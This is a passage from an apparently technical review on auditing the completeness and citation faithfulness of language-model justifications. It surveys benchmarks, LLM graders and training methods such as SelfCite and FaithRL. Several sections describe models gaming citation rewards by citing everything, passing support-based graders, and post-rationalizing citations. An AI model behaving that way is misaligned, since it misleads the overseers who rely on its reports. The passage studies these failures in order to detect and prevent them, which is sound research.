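Claude Opus 4.7 can also agree closely with people when the scores are spread out. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), it rated whether pairs of records described the same thing, as about half did, and its correlation with two human raters was 0.92. Matching records is much easier than assessing legal argument, but the comparison shows why a low correlation can't be blamed on the grader alone. It is easier to tell whether the grader is at fault when people agree with one another. In *When Consistency Does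 Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noise in their ratings could not explain a large disagreement with a model.

Agreement between a model and human raters also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, even though the members of each group agreed with one another reasonably well. A panel of practising human-rights lawyers might therefore agree with the model graders either more or less than the students did.

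The model graders agreed with one another more than the students did on thoroughness, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Raina and colleagues attribute this to a pattern that the models share. That is plausible, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. But a wider range of scores may account for some of the gap. The model graders marked twice as many steps as missing with the basic prompt, and each of those steps scored 0, which spread out their ratings. On conciseness, which has no such zeros, their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11.

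The study therefore shows neither that the model graders are bad nor that they are good enough to replace people. Adding students would be an inefficient way to find out, because by the first formula it would take about 40 to reach a reliability of 0.8. Including some deliberately weak answers or asking narrower questions would help more.

### Marking what the grader should look for

*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) uses 310 narrower questions from the Greek bar exams, and answers must cite both the facts of the case and articles of law. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle. The reference answer holds the assistant liable under one article and the dermatologist, as her employer, under another.

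Lawyers highlighted the parts of each reference answer that dealt with the facts, the cited articles and the analysis, and marked the crucial words within them. A grader given these marked spans checks whether an answer covers them, while a grader given only the reference answer has to determine which parts matter.

Two lawyers scored five models' answers to 87 questions, and their alpha was 0.74. Agreement was probably much higher here partly because the answers differed more, since one model failed the exam and often produced unusable text. Seven model graders then scored the answers with and without the spans. The researchers measured how closely each grader matched the lawyers on which of two models was better, and with what confidence. A perfect match scores 1, and a grader with no preference between any models would score at least 0.5.

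The spans raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.723 to 0.856 and GPT-4.1's from 0.807 to 0.855, close to the 0.85 that the two lawyers scored against each other. But they lowered Gemma-3-27B's score from 0.819 to 0.749 and GPT-4.1-nano's from 0.542 to 0.372, so an auditor should test the spans on the particular grader being used. These scores also come from ranking only five models. A grader could rank them correctly and still misjudge many individual answers, which matters to an auditor checking a single justification.

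### High grades with a third of the steps missing

A grader that judges overall quality can miss a lot. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the MSLR benchmark from 1,389 Chinese insider trading decisions. A legal team and a language model recorded about 43 items per decision, ranging from when the inside information arose to the final penalty. The researchers measured each tested model's step recall against these items.

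The best of 19 models, o1-mini, had a step recall of 72.5 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. But when DeepSeek-R1 graded the models' reasoning for logic and completeness, its own reasoning scored 94.8 out of 100 and o1-mini's scored 69.7. DeepSeek-R1 may have favored its own style.

Self-preference is probably not the whole explanation. QwQ-32B, a model from another company, had almost the same recall (65.7 percent) and almost the same grade (93.7). Legal experts also graded 380 of the answers from all 19 models and agreed with DeepSeek-R1's grade 88 percent of the time. Many of the recorded items are details such as dates and amounts, which a sound argument doesn't always need to repeat. Recall counts a missing date and a missing legal requirement equally, while a grade for overall quality may not show that either is missing.

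## Finding steps that long justifications leave out

When a justification omits an expected step, the auditor has to work out whether the argument still holds without it. This check matters most for long justifications, because they have more steps that could be left out.

A longer version of the Evan Hale question shows what can go wrong. Suppose it asks which town the son's manuscript is in, and the text gives four facts:

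- L1: Liam Hale, Evan Hale's son, wrote *Winter Letters*.
- L2: The exhibition catalogue lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7.
- L3: Entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum.
- L4: Harbor Museum is in Port Ellis.

A competing chain leads from the nephew's *Cedar Pages*, through entry E9 and West Museum, to the town of Ashby. A complete justification for Port Ellis includes all four facts and a citation for each.

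### Four ways to lose a step

| Loss | What the reader gets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step never written | Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters* (L1). Entry E7 is at Harbor Museum (L3), which is in Port Ellis (L4). | Nothing connects *Winter Letters* with entry E7 |
| Two steps merged | Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters* (L1). It is at Harbor Museum (L2, L3), which is in Port Ellis (L4). | The text is shorter, and the argument still holds |
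| Step written without its evidence | All four steps, but no citation for the catalogue listing | The reader has to search for the listing |
| Step left in the hidden reasoning | The same text as when the step was never written | The reader has the same gap, although the model did write the step down |

Merging is harmless here because the merged step cites both L2 and L3. If it cited only L3, it would fail the support check, since L3 doesn't mention *Winter Letters*.

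Readers can't tell from the justification whether the model left a missing step in its hidden reasoning or never wrote it at all, but the two cases need different fixes. For example, if the missing step is a catalogue listing and the hidden reasoning contains it, the model only has to report it. If the listing appears nowhere, the model may have guessed.

### Looking for the gaps

1. List the links that the conclusion needs. The auditor should do this before reading the justification, so that its wording doesn't shape the list. It helps to work backward: Port Ellis depends on the museum, the museum on the catalogue entry, and the entry on the manuscript. If there is an expert reference, it can supply the list.
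2. Match each link to the text, and record whether the justification states it with evidence, states it without evidence, merges it with another link, or omits it.
3. For each unmatched link, ask whether the conclusion still follows from what the model wrote. One way is to look for a case where every written step is true and the conclusion is false. If E7 were *Cedar Pages*, the justification in the first row of the table would contain only true statements about the museum and the town, but the son's manuscript could be anywhere. The gap is therefore real.
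4. Put the missing link back and ask again. If the conclusion still doesn't follow, there is another gap.

A model might write, "Liam Hale, Evan Hale's son, wrote *Winter Letters* (L1). It is on display at Harbor Museum (L3), which is in Port Ellis."

| Link | In the justification | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Son to *Winter Letters* | Stated, cites L1 | Complete |
| *Winter Letters* to entry E7 | Merged into the claim about the museum, L2 not cited | Evidence missing |
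| Entry E7 to Harbor Museum | Merged into the same claim, cites L3 | Evidence present, but useless without L2 |
| Harbor Museum to Port Ellis | Stated, no citation | Evidence missing |

A lenient grader would find all four links here, and a strict one would find only two. Neither score would show the auditor that the written argument is sound but lacks two citations.

Model graders are weak at the third step of the procedure. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) reports that models struggle to judge whether a set of premises is sufficient. A grader that can see the conclusion may also fill the gap without flagging it. It is safer to hide the conclusion, show the grader the question and the written steps, and ask what follows from them. If the grader can't name a town, the written steps are incomplete.

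### Why length matters

Suppose a model includes each required step with probability p, and each omission is independent of the others. The chance that it includes all n steps is then pⁿ. With p = 0.95:

- three steps: 0.95³ = 86 percent
- four steps: 0.95⁴ = 81 percent
- ten steps: 0.95¹⁰ = 60 percent

Average step recall would be 95 percent at every length, so an auditor who reports only the average would miss the difference. The model would have to include each step 99.5 percent of the time for 95 percent of its ten-step justifications to be complete.

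### Do steps fail independently?

The formula assumes that p is the same for short and long arguments. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) tested a similar assumption with mazes. Models had to list every move needed to reach a goal, including detours to collect keys for locked doors.

The share of mazes solved fell with the number of actions L roughly as exp(−L/L₀), where L₀ is a constant for each model. Independent errors at a fixed rate per action would produce this kind of curve. L₀ was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to getting each action right 98.8 percent of the time, and 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, equivalent to about 54 percent.

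However, the positions of the errors don't fit a fixed error rate. A model was substantially more likely to go wrong at step 5 of an 80-step problem than at step 5 of a 20-step problem, while a fixed rate would make the two equally likely. Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to plan the whole route, which hurts them from the beginning. The smooth curve is consistent with this, because it depends only on the total risk over a route and not on where the errors fall.

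If the same is true of justifications, 60 percent is too high. A model that includes 95 percent of the steps in short arguments might include only 90 percent in ten-step arguments, and then only 35 percent of the ten-step arguments would be complete.

The mazes also show that omission can be the main way a model fails. As routes got longer, Llama 4 Maverick's listed actions remained mostly correct, but it left out more and more of the necessary ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes skipped the detour to collect a key. But a maze can't be solved without its key, whereas a justification can omit a sentence without changing the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether models can solve long problems, and provides little evidence about how fully they report a solution they have found.

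Other results suggest that the formula can be too pessimistic. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning of five models on 175 questions about US civil procedure:

| Model | Steps per answer | Error-free steps | Correct answers | Correct with no errors | Predicted share with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.66 | 49% | 45% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.70 | 61% | 42% | 22% | 16% |
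| GPT-4-turbo | 4.63 | 74% | 73% | 42% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.10 | 62% | 37% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.56 | 78% | 74% | 45% | 26% |

The last column applies the formula to each model's average, so for GPT-4o it is 0.784 to the power of 5.56. All five models produced more flawless arguments than the formula predicts, most likely because errors cluster in the harder questions, leaving more of the easy ones without errors. Omissions may cluster too, but these figures cover only errors in the steps the models wrote.

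The table also shows that the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate how complete a justification is. Mistral-7B wrote more steps than GPT-4-turbo and got half as many answers right. Mishra and colleagues found that much of the models' reasoning restated the question, and that most errors were in the smaller part that drew new inferences. They have a label for correct conclusions drawn from incomplete premises, but acknowledge that they didn't measure completeness directly.

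### Four-hop questions and a level result in chemistry

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 967 four-hop questions, each with four sub-questions and their answers. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The model has to identify George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then calculate that N is 35, and finally find the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael.

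The researchers asked the full questions and the sub-questions separately, all as multiple choice. For each sub-question, they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier ones. These are the accuracies, in percent, when the models reasoned step by step:

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Product of the four | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66 | 70.8 |
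| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65 | 72.6 |

If errors were independent, the models would match the product. They did slightly better, and lucky guesses among the four options could explain the whole difference.

The last hop was the hardest even when models were given the correct answers to earlier hops. When models answered without reasoning first, their average error rate on the last hop was about 28 percent with those correct answers and 33 percent when they had to rely on their own. Errors carried over from earlier hops therefore explain only a small part of the last hop's difficulty.

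Even when the models could answer all four sub-questions separately, they got only about 60 percent of the full questions right without reasoning first, and about 82 percent when they reasoned first. Gu and colleagues did not check whether the models' written reasoning included the four steps, but their sub-questions would make a good list of required steps.

Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 971 chemistry questions with one to four hops and gave the models the relevant passages. Accuracy was slightly lower on two-hop questions than on single-hop ones, then stayed nearly level up to four hops. The reasoning models wrote more as the number of hops grew, so questions with more hops seem to have needed more work.

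The result is a useful warning against assuming that every extra hop lowers accuracy, but the study's design probably flattened the trend. The researchers dropped every question that all the models got wrong, which may have removed the hardest long ones. They also supplied only relevant passages, so the models didn't have to find the evidence among distractors.

Some of the questions may also have shortcuts. One asks which process uses a substance made from carbon dioxide as a non-gaseous surrogate to form carboxylic acids safely. The model is meant to identify the substance as formic acid first, but the passage about carbonylation describes such surrogates, so a model can answer "carbonylation reactions" without that step. According to the appendix, the models' accuracy without passages fell as the number of hops increased, but the main text suggests no such trend.

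### Arguing for a known answer

A model that already has the right answer can still fail to explain it. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) tests this with EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 school science questions. For each question, human annotators wrote a tree of small inferences that leads from basic facts to the answer. In the main test, a language model received the question, the answer and about 30 sentences, only some of which it needed, and had to write the tree.

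| Steps in the reference tree | Questions | F1 for the facts chosen | All facts right | Whole tree right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 97.0 | 87.4% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 90.5 | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 52 | 87.5 | 32.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 38 | 87.9 | 31.6% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 28 | 87.3 | 32.1% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 51 | 76.5 | 5.9% | 0% |

Average F1 fell slowly, but the share of trees with exactly the right facts fell sharply. Judged by F1 alone, the model would seem to perform fairly well at five steps.

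The scoring in the last column is too strict because it counts only the annotators' tree and reorderings of it as correct. In an easier version of the task without irrelevant sentences, people judged 58 percent of 50 sampled trees to be completely correct, while the automatic score was about 36 percent. Long arguments usually allow more arrangements of the same facts, so the scoring probably exaggerates the drop. The facts column is fairer because different valid trees often use the same facts.

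About half of the imperfect trees that Dalvi and colleagues examined had wrong or missing facts. One tree was meant to explain why moving toward carbon dioxide helps mosquitoes find food, but it left out that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so it couldn't show that animals are food for them. In 47 percent of the faulty individual steps, the conclusion didn't follow from the facts the model cited for it, because the model drew on something else in the input.

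*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) added a second model that checks each step. The reference proofs averaged 3.2 steps, while generated proofs averaged 2.6 when written all at once, 2.7 when written step by step, and 2.9 with the checker. The shortfall could mean that the systems left out steps, merged them, or found shorter routes. Comparing the facts used helps to distinguish these cases, because leaving out a step usually drops its facts, while merging steps keeps them. The system chose exactly the right facts 59 percent of the time with the checker, 57 percent without it, and 46 percent when writing the proof at once, so the longer proofs were more complete and not only split into more steps.

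Giving a model the answer can also make it more likely to skip steps. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the conclusion is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. An earlier system wrote an intermediate step that mentions June 2, a date that appears in neither of the two premises it gave for that step.

Both studies used small models trained for the task, but the problem persists in later models. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) gave language models the correct answers to questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and asked them to explain why those answers were correct, with or without the supporting evidence. The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even when the model could answer the question correctly on its own. They commonly left out key facts, used flawed reasoning or added irrelevant material.

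Supplying the evidence helped a lot on HotpotQA, where questions have two hops, but it helped less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue, where they have up to four. This fits the idea that longer arguments are harder to report, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Developers often train other models on explanations like these, and those models could learn to leave out the same facts.

### Scoring steps over a whole novel

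Some of the longest arguments with reference steps come from detective novels. *DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,200 multiple-choice questions about these novels and lists the steps in the detective's reasoning, which are clues from the text or inferences and average 8.5 per question. The model reads the novel up to the point where the answer appears, about 118,000 tokens on average. GPT-4 then counts how many of the detective's steps are in the model's reasoning.

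| Model | Correct answers | Reference steps covered | Steps covered without the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.0% | 37.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.0% | 27.4% | 11.0% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 23.8% | 11.6% |

Claude 3 Opus was usually right but covered only about three of the eight or nine steps. Strict grading doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4, the grader, also counted steps that the reasoning only implied, and it agreed with human judges 92 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.83). The models covered some steps even when they knew only the book's title and author, as the last column shows.

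These models are old, and their low coverage has several possible causes. A model can pick the right option from four without finding all the clues, or it may find them and not mention them. The second possibility is a particular problem for o1-mini, because its reasoning is hidden. The detective's reasoning may also contain more than the answer needs.

### When a missing step isn't a gap

One question in *DetectiveQA* asks why Miss Sainsbury Seale disappeared. The reference has five steps: she left her luggage behind, so she probably didn't leave voluntarily; she had arranged to meet a friend for dinner, so she would normally have returned to the hotel; she therefore met an untimely end. A model that mentions only the luggage and the conclusion omits the dinner and what it implies. The dinner strengthens the argument, but the luggage already points to the same answer, so an auditor should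 record the justification as less well supported rather than as missing a necessary step.

Whether a step is missing also depends on the reader. Dalvi and colleagues asked their annotators to include everything a young child would need to know, so the trees contain statements such as "a mirror is a kind of reflective object". A physicist would leave that out, and no adult reader would need it. The four links in the Hale example also omit the step that a manuscript on display in a museum is in the same town as the museum.

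A sensible rule is to count a link as missing only if the intended reader can't supply it. Readers can work out that a manuscript is in the same town as the museum that holds it, but they can't guess that *Winter Letters* is entry E7. A justification therefore needs to include facts that appear only in the source, but it can usually leave out common knowledge.

Graders can also report a gap that isn't there if they read each step in isolation. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and may stay afterward. Legally, she is domiciled in Colorado if she intends to stay indefinitely. A model wrote that her intent was ambiguous, and GPT-4o marked this as a misreading, arguing that open-ended plans count as indefinite intent. But the researchers also call her plans ambiguous, and the model's conclusion connected those plans to the legal test by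 saying that she had no definite plans to leave.

### Failing to solve and failing to report

A step can be missing because the model never worked it out or because the model didn't report it. Most of the studies can detect only one of these failures:

| Study | What the model had to produce | What the score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ramezanali and colleagues | Every action in a route | Failure to solve |
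| Gu and colleagues | Answers to full questions and to each hop | Failure to solve, and at which hop |
| Khodadad and colleagues | A short answer | Failure to solve |
| Dalvi and colleagues | An argument for a given answer | Failure to build the argument |
| Xu and colleagues | An answer and its reasoning | Missing steps, but not why they are missing |
| *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* | An unaided answer, and an explanation of the correct one | Incomplete explanations of questions the model can answer |

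The last study comes closest to separating the two failures, but a correct answer doesn't prove that a model took every step. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, gave an older OpenAI model 100 HotpotQA questions with mostly irrelevant context. The model answered 73 correctly but selected both necessary facts for only 66. It therefore answered at least seven questions correctly without selecting both facts, and Zhang suggests that some questions have shortcuts.

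None of these studies compares hidden reasoning with the written justification. An auditor who can see both should search each for the missing step. If "*Winter Letters* is entry E7" appears in the hidden reasoning but not in the justification, the model worked out the step and failed to report it.

If the link is in neither text, or the hidden reasoning isn't available, the auditor can run the removal test on L2. The text needs at least three manuscripts and entries so that the model can't guess by elimination. If removing L2 changes the answer to "unknown" but the control deletion doesn't change it, the model probably relied on the catalogue listing without reporting it, and asking for a fuller justification may be enough. If the answer is still Port Ellis after L2 is removed, a fuller justification might only add a step that the model never took.

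## Getting models to cite the evidence they use

Asking a model for a fuller justification can add text without changing how the model reaches its answer. Developers can intervene more directly by restricting the form of the argument, using the proof to select the answer, or rewarding the model for its citations during training.

Such a reward can target support, meaning that the cited text backs the statement, or use, meaning that the statement depends on the cited text. A developer can test for use only by changing the text and measuring the model's response. In the Berlin example, a model that remembers the answer and then cites a passage that agrees would earn the full reward for support. Training on support alone could therefore make post-rationalized citations more accurate and harder to spot without making them less common.

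### One fact or one inference per step

In SAFE, Kwon and colleagues have the model write one step at a time. An attribution step states one fact from one passage and cites that passage. A logical step compares or combines earlier steps and may not add anything new from the passages. A second model, the verifier, checks each step against the question, the passages and the earlier steps. If it accepts the step, it gives instructions for the next one. Otherwise, it identifies the error, explains it and gives instructions for fixing it.

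For the Hale question, the model could not open with "*Winter Letters* is at Harbor Museum (S2)", because nothing yet connects *Winter Letters* with Evan Hale's son. Kwon and colleagues call this error premature attribution. In one of their examples, the question is which of two films had the director who died earlier. A model that checked its own steps looked up a director's date of death before connecting him with a film, and answered with the director's name. The separate verifier rejected that first step, and the model then named the right film.

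Kwon and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 multi-hop questions. Average accuracy was 76.7 percent with no verifier, 75.2 percent when the models checked their own steps, and 85.6 percent with SAFE. The paper's current version reports a gain of 8.8 points, up from 8.4 in the April 2026 version. The gain remains when a different model grades the answers. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained about 3 points each, but they were tested on only 300 questions. SAFE makes a moderate number of model calls, averaging fewer than 15 per question.

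Two string-matching scores for the answers also rose. The only other reported measures are the cost and the errors that the verifier found. About 64 percent of those errors were steps that repeated something, went off topic or otherwise made no progress. None of these measures is an independent rating of whether the finished steps were supported.

Some of the gain probably comes from the verifier's instructions. With Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 81.9 percent when the verifier only explained errors and 85.5 percent when it only gave instructions. The verifier therefore helps plan the answer, so if an auditor running a removal test deletes S1 from the model's input but not from the verifier's, the verifier can still pass the content of S1 to the model.

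In one experiment that comes close to a removal test, Kwon and colleagues took away one required passage to see whether the verifier could request what was missing. Three models answered 85.8 percent of the questions correctly with new passages from a search, and still answered 44.9 percent correctly without them. Some of those answers must be guesses, since many questions in these datasets have only two plausible answers. Still, writing in small steps doesn't stop a model from reaching an answer without the evidence. To find out whether SAFE's citations are faithful, an auditor would have to delete the cited passages from finished justifications and compare the results with a matched control.

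### Letting the proof choose the answer

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) chooses among candidate answers based on the argument for each. It turns each candidate into a statement and has a model write premises that would entail it. The same model then scores how likely each premise is to be true and how likely the inference is to be valid. The proof score is the product of these scores. If the model has low confidence in a premise, the system can look for a proof of that premise too.

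Here is an example with invented scores, for a question about which object conducts electricity:

| Candidate | First premise | Second premise | Inference | Proof score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suit of armor | It is made of metal: 0.98 | Metals conduct electricity: 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A wooden chair | It is made of wood: 0.99 | Wood conducts electricity: 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The system picks the suit of armor because the proof for that answer scores higher. If the model's confidence that metals conduct electricity fell to 0.04, the system would pick the chair. The proof therefore accurately describes how the system selected the answer, which an ordinary justification may not do.

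The guarantee doesn't cover how the model wrote the proof. The model starts from a candidate answer and works backward to premises that would support it, and it will do this for any candidate. An early version, which didn't yet check its premises, generated a proof that a rabbit has six legs from the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. Each proof is at first a rationalization, and it affects the answer only through its score. The proof also doesn't explain why the model is confident in a premise.

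A premise can also assume the conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the system got wrong but the model got right when asked directly. In about a fifth of these, a premise nearly repeated the answer. The proof still selects the answer in such a case, but its score reflects little more than the model's direct guess.

Choosing answers by proof barely changed accuracy. The system scored 75.2 percent with or without proofs on one set of science questions, and 75.4 percent with proofs and 74.1 percent without on another. Human raters judged that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70 percent of the proofs for correct answers. The method was slow, taking about 360 seconds per question. Tafjord and colleagues also tried using either the proof or the direct answer, whichever had higher confidence. This no longer guaranteed that the chosen answer was the one with the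 best proof, which it wasn't in 14 to 17 percent of cases, and it did not significantly improve accuracy.

Entailer drew its premises from parametric memory, so it had no sources to cite. A developer could adapt it so that a premise gets a high score only if a source sentence states it. Deleting S1 should then sharply lower the score of the proof for Harbor Museum. If the score stayed high, the scorer would be supplying the missing fact from memory or inferring it by elimination.

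### Rewarding citations that the model needs

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the removal test into a reward. Like ContextCite, SelfCite measures how probable a statement remains when parts of the text are missing, but it uses the result to improve the citations that the model writes. For a statement r, a full text C and cited sentences E, the reward has two parts:

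- Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- Hold = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

These are logarithmic versions of DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better. When the two are added, the full-text term cancels:

Reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a model gives the statement "The manuscript by Evan Hale's son is on display at Harbor Museum" a probability of 0.40 on the full text. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, four possible citations would score as follows:

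| Cited | p without the cited text | p with only the cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 3.00 | −0.11 | 2.89 |
| S2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.30 | −0.69 | 1.61 |
| S3 and S4 | 0.44 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −3.69 | −3.78 |
| All four | 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.69 |

The reward correctly prefers S1 and S2 to S2 alone, and it rejects the two sentences about the nephew.

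Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a response, then sampled ten alternative citations for each statement, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. This method needs no training but requires access to the model's probabilities. In the second, they trained the model on 2,000 document-question pairs to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. The statements were the same in both versions, so the training did not directly push the model to change them.

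GPT-4o then judged whether the citations supported the statements in five sets of long-document tasks. The average F1 was 73.8 for the original model, 77.5 with selection, 77.9 with training, and 79.1 with both. The correctness of the answers barely changed.

### How a removal reward can go wrong

The last row of the table shows that the easiest way to exploit the reward is to cite everything. This works because removing the cited text leaves nothing useful, while keeping only the cited text loses nothing. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues excluded most citations longer than 384 tokens. They also padded the rejected responses with random nearby citations, so that the model couldn't learn simply to cite more. Without the padding, the average citation was 153 tokens long instead of 106, and F1 on HotpotQA was 60.5 instead of 71.5, which is lower than the 64.1 the model scored before training.

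The padding didn't completely solve the problem. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, the average citation reached 195 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4. The researchers suggest that the model drifted too far from the responses in its training data. Developers who use this reward should track citation length and stop training early.

Redundant sources distort the reward in a different way. Suppose the statement is "*Winter Letters* is on display at Harbor Museum" and S5 repeats S2. Citing S2 alone scores about zero, as it would in a removal test, while citing both might score 3.0. The reward therefore encourages the model to cite every copy, which does the reader no great harm. Because of the hold term, citing S2 alone still scores higher than citing an irrelevant source. A citation to the museum's opening hours would score about −3.0, since the statement is improbable given that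 sentence alone.

The reward also can't make a citation faithful when the statement came from the model's memory. If a model assigns 95 percent probability to "Berlin" with or without any document, every citation that doesn't mislead it gets a reward of about zero. The system still attaches the citation with the highest reward. A better rule would set a minimum reward and mark a statement as unsourced if no citation reaches it.

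In multi-step arguments, SelfCite leaves the model's earlier statements in place when it removes the cited text, so its reward measures only the text's direct effect. SelfCite can therefore teach a model to cite S1 at step 1, but it gives little reward for citing S1 again at the conclusion.

### Rewarding steps that match the evidence

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the steps of an argument as well as its answer. Llama-3.3-70B grades each step against the evidence annotated for the question. If the answer is right, training reinforces only the steps that match the evidence, and if it is wrong, training discourages only the steps that don't match.

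Suppose a model reaches the answer Harbor Museum by writing "Harbor Museum is the first museum mentioned" and then "*Winter Letters* is at Harbor Museum". This training would reinforce the second step but not the first. If another attempt correctly says that Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters* but wrongly answers West Museum, the training would neither reinforce nor discourage the correct step. Ordinary training on final answers would reinforce every step of the first attempt and discourage every step of the second.

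The reward for an answer depends on how often the model was right and wrong before training. A right answer gets the model's original rate of wrong answers, a wrong answer gets minus its original rate of right answers, and "I don't know" gets zero when the question has an answer. If the model was originally right 60 percent of the time and wrong 20 percent, a right answer gets +0.2 and a wrong one gets −0.6. Guessing then raises the expected reward only if the guess is more than 75 percent likely to be right, since 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.6 × 0.25.

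FaithRL raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's steps that matched the evidence from 51.4 to 82.5 percent over the course of training. Ordinary training on final answers did not meaningfully raise it. FaithRL needed 13.7 percent more GPU time, and it also required annotated evidence for every training question, which many fields don't have.

The grader that produced those percentages also supplied the reward. It checks for support, so a model that can already produce the answer can earn the full reward by writing out the annotated facts. The gains were smaller on math problems, which weren't part of the training. The share of steps that matched the reference solution was 74.1 percent on one set, compared with 67.5 percent after ordinary training, and 52.3 percent on another, compared with 45.2 percent.

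Gui and colleagues also included questions whose text lacked a necessary document, where the right response is "I don't know". These averages over three datasets, in percent, come from their detailed results:

| Model and training | Right answer, evidence complete | "I don't know", evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL | 77.0 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 78.2 | 87.5 |
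| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 70.7 | 94.1 |

The models became better at declining when the evidence was missing, as a model that relies on its sources should, but they also answered fewer of the questions they could have answered. For Qwen, the answer reward alone cut wrong answers from 14.4 to 8.8 percent, and adding the step reward lowered them only slightly more, to 7.3 percent. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from declining more often.

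The missing-document questions are also easier for the models than a real removal test. For two of the three datasets, Gui and colleagues discarded every question that Qwen2.5-7B could still answer in any of 32 attempts without the document. This ensures that the questions are unanswerable, but it removes the cases where memory or a shortcut gives the answer, which is where post-rationalization is most likely.

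### Search agents and their written thoughts

A search agent repeatedly writes its thoughts, searches and reads the results. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measure three links between these steps: whether each search follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought properly uses the results, and whether the answer follows from the last thought. Their training method, VERITAS, adds these measures to the reward for a correct answer.

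The second link was weak in agents trained only to answer correctly. On HotpotQA, a model grader accepted 56 percent of the thoughts that Search-R1 wrote after reading search results. An agent can evidently answer just as well when its written thoughts rarely contain the answer. One variant of Search-R1 answered 48.8 percent of a set of single-fact questions correctly, slightly more than the standard version, but its answer appeared in its last thought only 3 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the standard version.

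VERITAS improved accuracy over a comparable Search-R1 model, and also strengthened the link between search results and thoughts by about 14 percent and the link between thoughts and answer by about 7.7 percent. The measured strength of the second link depends on the checker. For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, searching for the answer's words in the last thought gave 77 percent, while an entailment classifier gave 46 percent.

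All three measures compare one part of the agent's record with another, so they reward support. Suppose an agent remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes that it needs to look up the capital, searches, writes that the passage names Berlin, and answers Berlin. It passes all three measures, although it would have given the same answer without any passage. VERITAS does make the record easier to follow, and an auditor can test more when the agent writes down what it found.

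### Checking a trained model with a different test

A model can learn to pass the particular check used to reward it, so the best evidence comes from a check that wasn't used in training. SelfCite has the clearest result of this kind. GPT-4o's judgments, which were not part of SelfCite's reward, show that rewarding a model for citing the evidence it uses can also improve how well its citations support its statements. Chuang and colleagues didn't report how much removing the new citations affected the statements, so the results don't show whether the trained model's citations better reflect the evidence it uses. The gains reported for VERITAS are on the same measures used to reward it, and FaithRL's missing-document questions resemble some of those it trained on.

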